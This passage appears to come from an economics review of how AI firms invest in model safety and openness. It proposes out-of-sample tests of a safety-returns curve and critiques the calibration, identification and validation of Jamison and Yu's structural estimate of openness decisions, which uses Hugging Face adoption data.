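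The choice of curve also matters for policy. If Tsoy's curve is right, upstream work adds little to the safety of a firm that already has plenty of its own data. Upstream work helps every firm by the same proportion if the alternative is right, so a rule that leaves all safety work to downstream firms would be more wasteful.

To test whether the curve applies to other industries, the researchers could repeat the grid for travel, medical and legal assistants, estimate ρ from two of them and predict the third. Each test should compare the curve with the alternative above and with a simple average.

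Searches found no published calibration of such a model on public language models and safety datasets, so there is no split-sample result to compare with these proposals.

### An estimate from Hugging Face

The closest example concerns openness instead of safety. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, ask why companies give away models that are expensive to build. They make a structural estimate, meaning they assume companies choose what is best for themselves and look for the costs and benefits that would explain those choices.

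Jamison and Yu's data covers 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. Hugging Face shows how many developers built on each model every month. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging ratings for its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and deployment.

They first estimated how openness affects adoption. If q is a model's score on an intelligence index from 0 to 1, greater openness changes the logarithm of its adoption odds at a rate of

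6.45 − 14.92 · q

At the median score of 0.17, openness attracts developers, but above 0.43 it is associated with lower adoption. A second regression suggests that 100 more downstream developers raise the quality of a company's next model by about 0.05, perhaps because the company learns from their work.

Jamison and Yu then assumed that each company opens its model until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit:

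marginal cost = φ · X1 + ν · X2

X1 measures the effect on current adoption, and X2 measures the effect on the quality of the next model. The unknown parameters φ and ν are the values of these effects to the company. The researchers found that short-term benefits cover less than half the cost of openness, and concluded that companies expect most of their gains to come later.

The calculation uses inconsistent values of φ, a problem that a safety study could easily share. Nobody observes the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu set φ to 2.5 and chose the cost parameters that best reproduced the companies' choices. Holding those costs fixed, they then estimated φ and got 0.03, about one eightieth of the starting value. Repeating the two steps until the values agree would resolve the inconsistency, but they report that this was numerically unstable. The split between short-term and long-term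 benefits therefore depends on costs derived from a value of φ that is inconsistent with the later estimate.

The parameter for the extra cost of opening a model close to the technological frontier was also hard to identify. Its estimate was almost zero, but Jamison and Yu do not conclude that this cost is absent, because their adoption equation already makes openness less attractive for better models, which absorbs much of the same variation. Similarly, ρ and β are hard to tell apart without downstream data because they affect the observations in nearly the same way.

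The method was tested on simulated companies with known values of φ and ν. Over 100 simulations, the average estimate of φ was 2.498 against a true value of 2.5, and that of ν was 50,011 against 50,000. This is good evidence that the last step works if the model is correct, but little evidence that real companies behave this way. The reported results do not include recovered values for the cost parameters. Each simulation also had 100 firms over 50 periods, whereas the real estimate used 324 observations from at most five companies.

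The main analysis does not include a test on held-out companies or models. Leaving out one company at a time would be a demanding test, because the companies seem to differ. When Jamison and Yu estimated φ separately for four of them, only Qwen's value was clearly above zero. They could also fit the model to releases through the end of 2024 and predict how open the 2025 releases would be.

A similar study of safety would require knowing how much safety data each company used, which few disclose. Researchers could estimate ρ and β from controlled training runs without that information. Predicting how much each side will invest with Tsoy's model also requires a firm's losses from accidents and the provider's bargaining power, which training runs could not measure.
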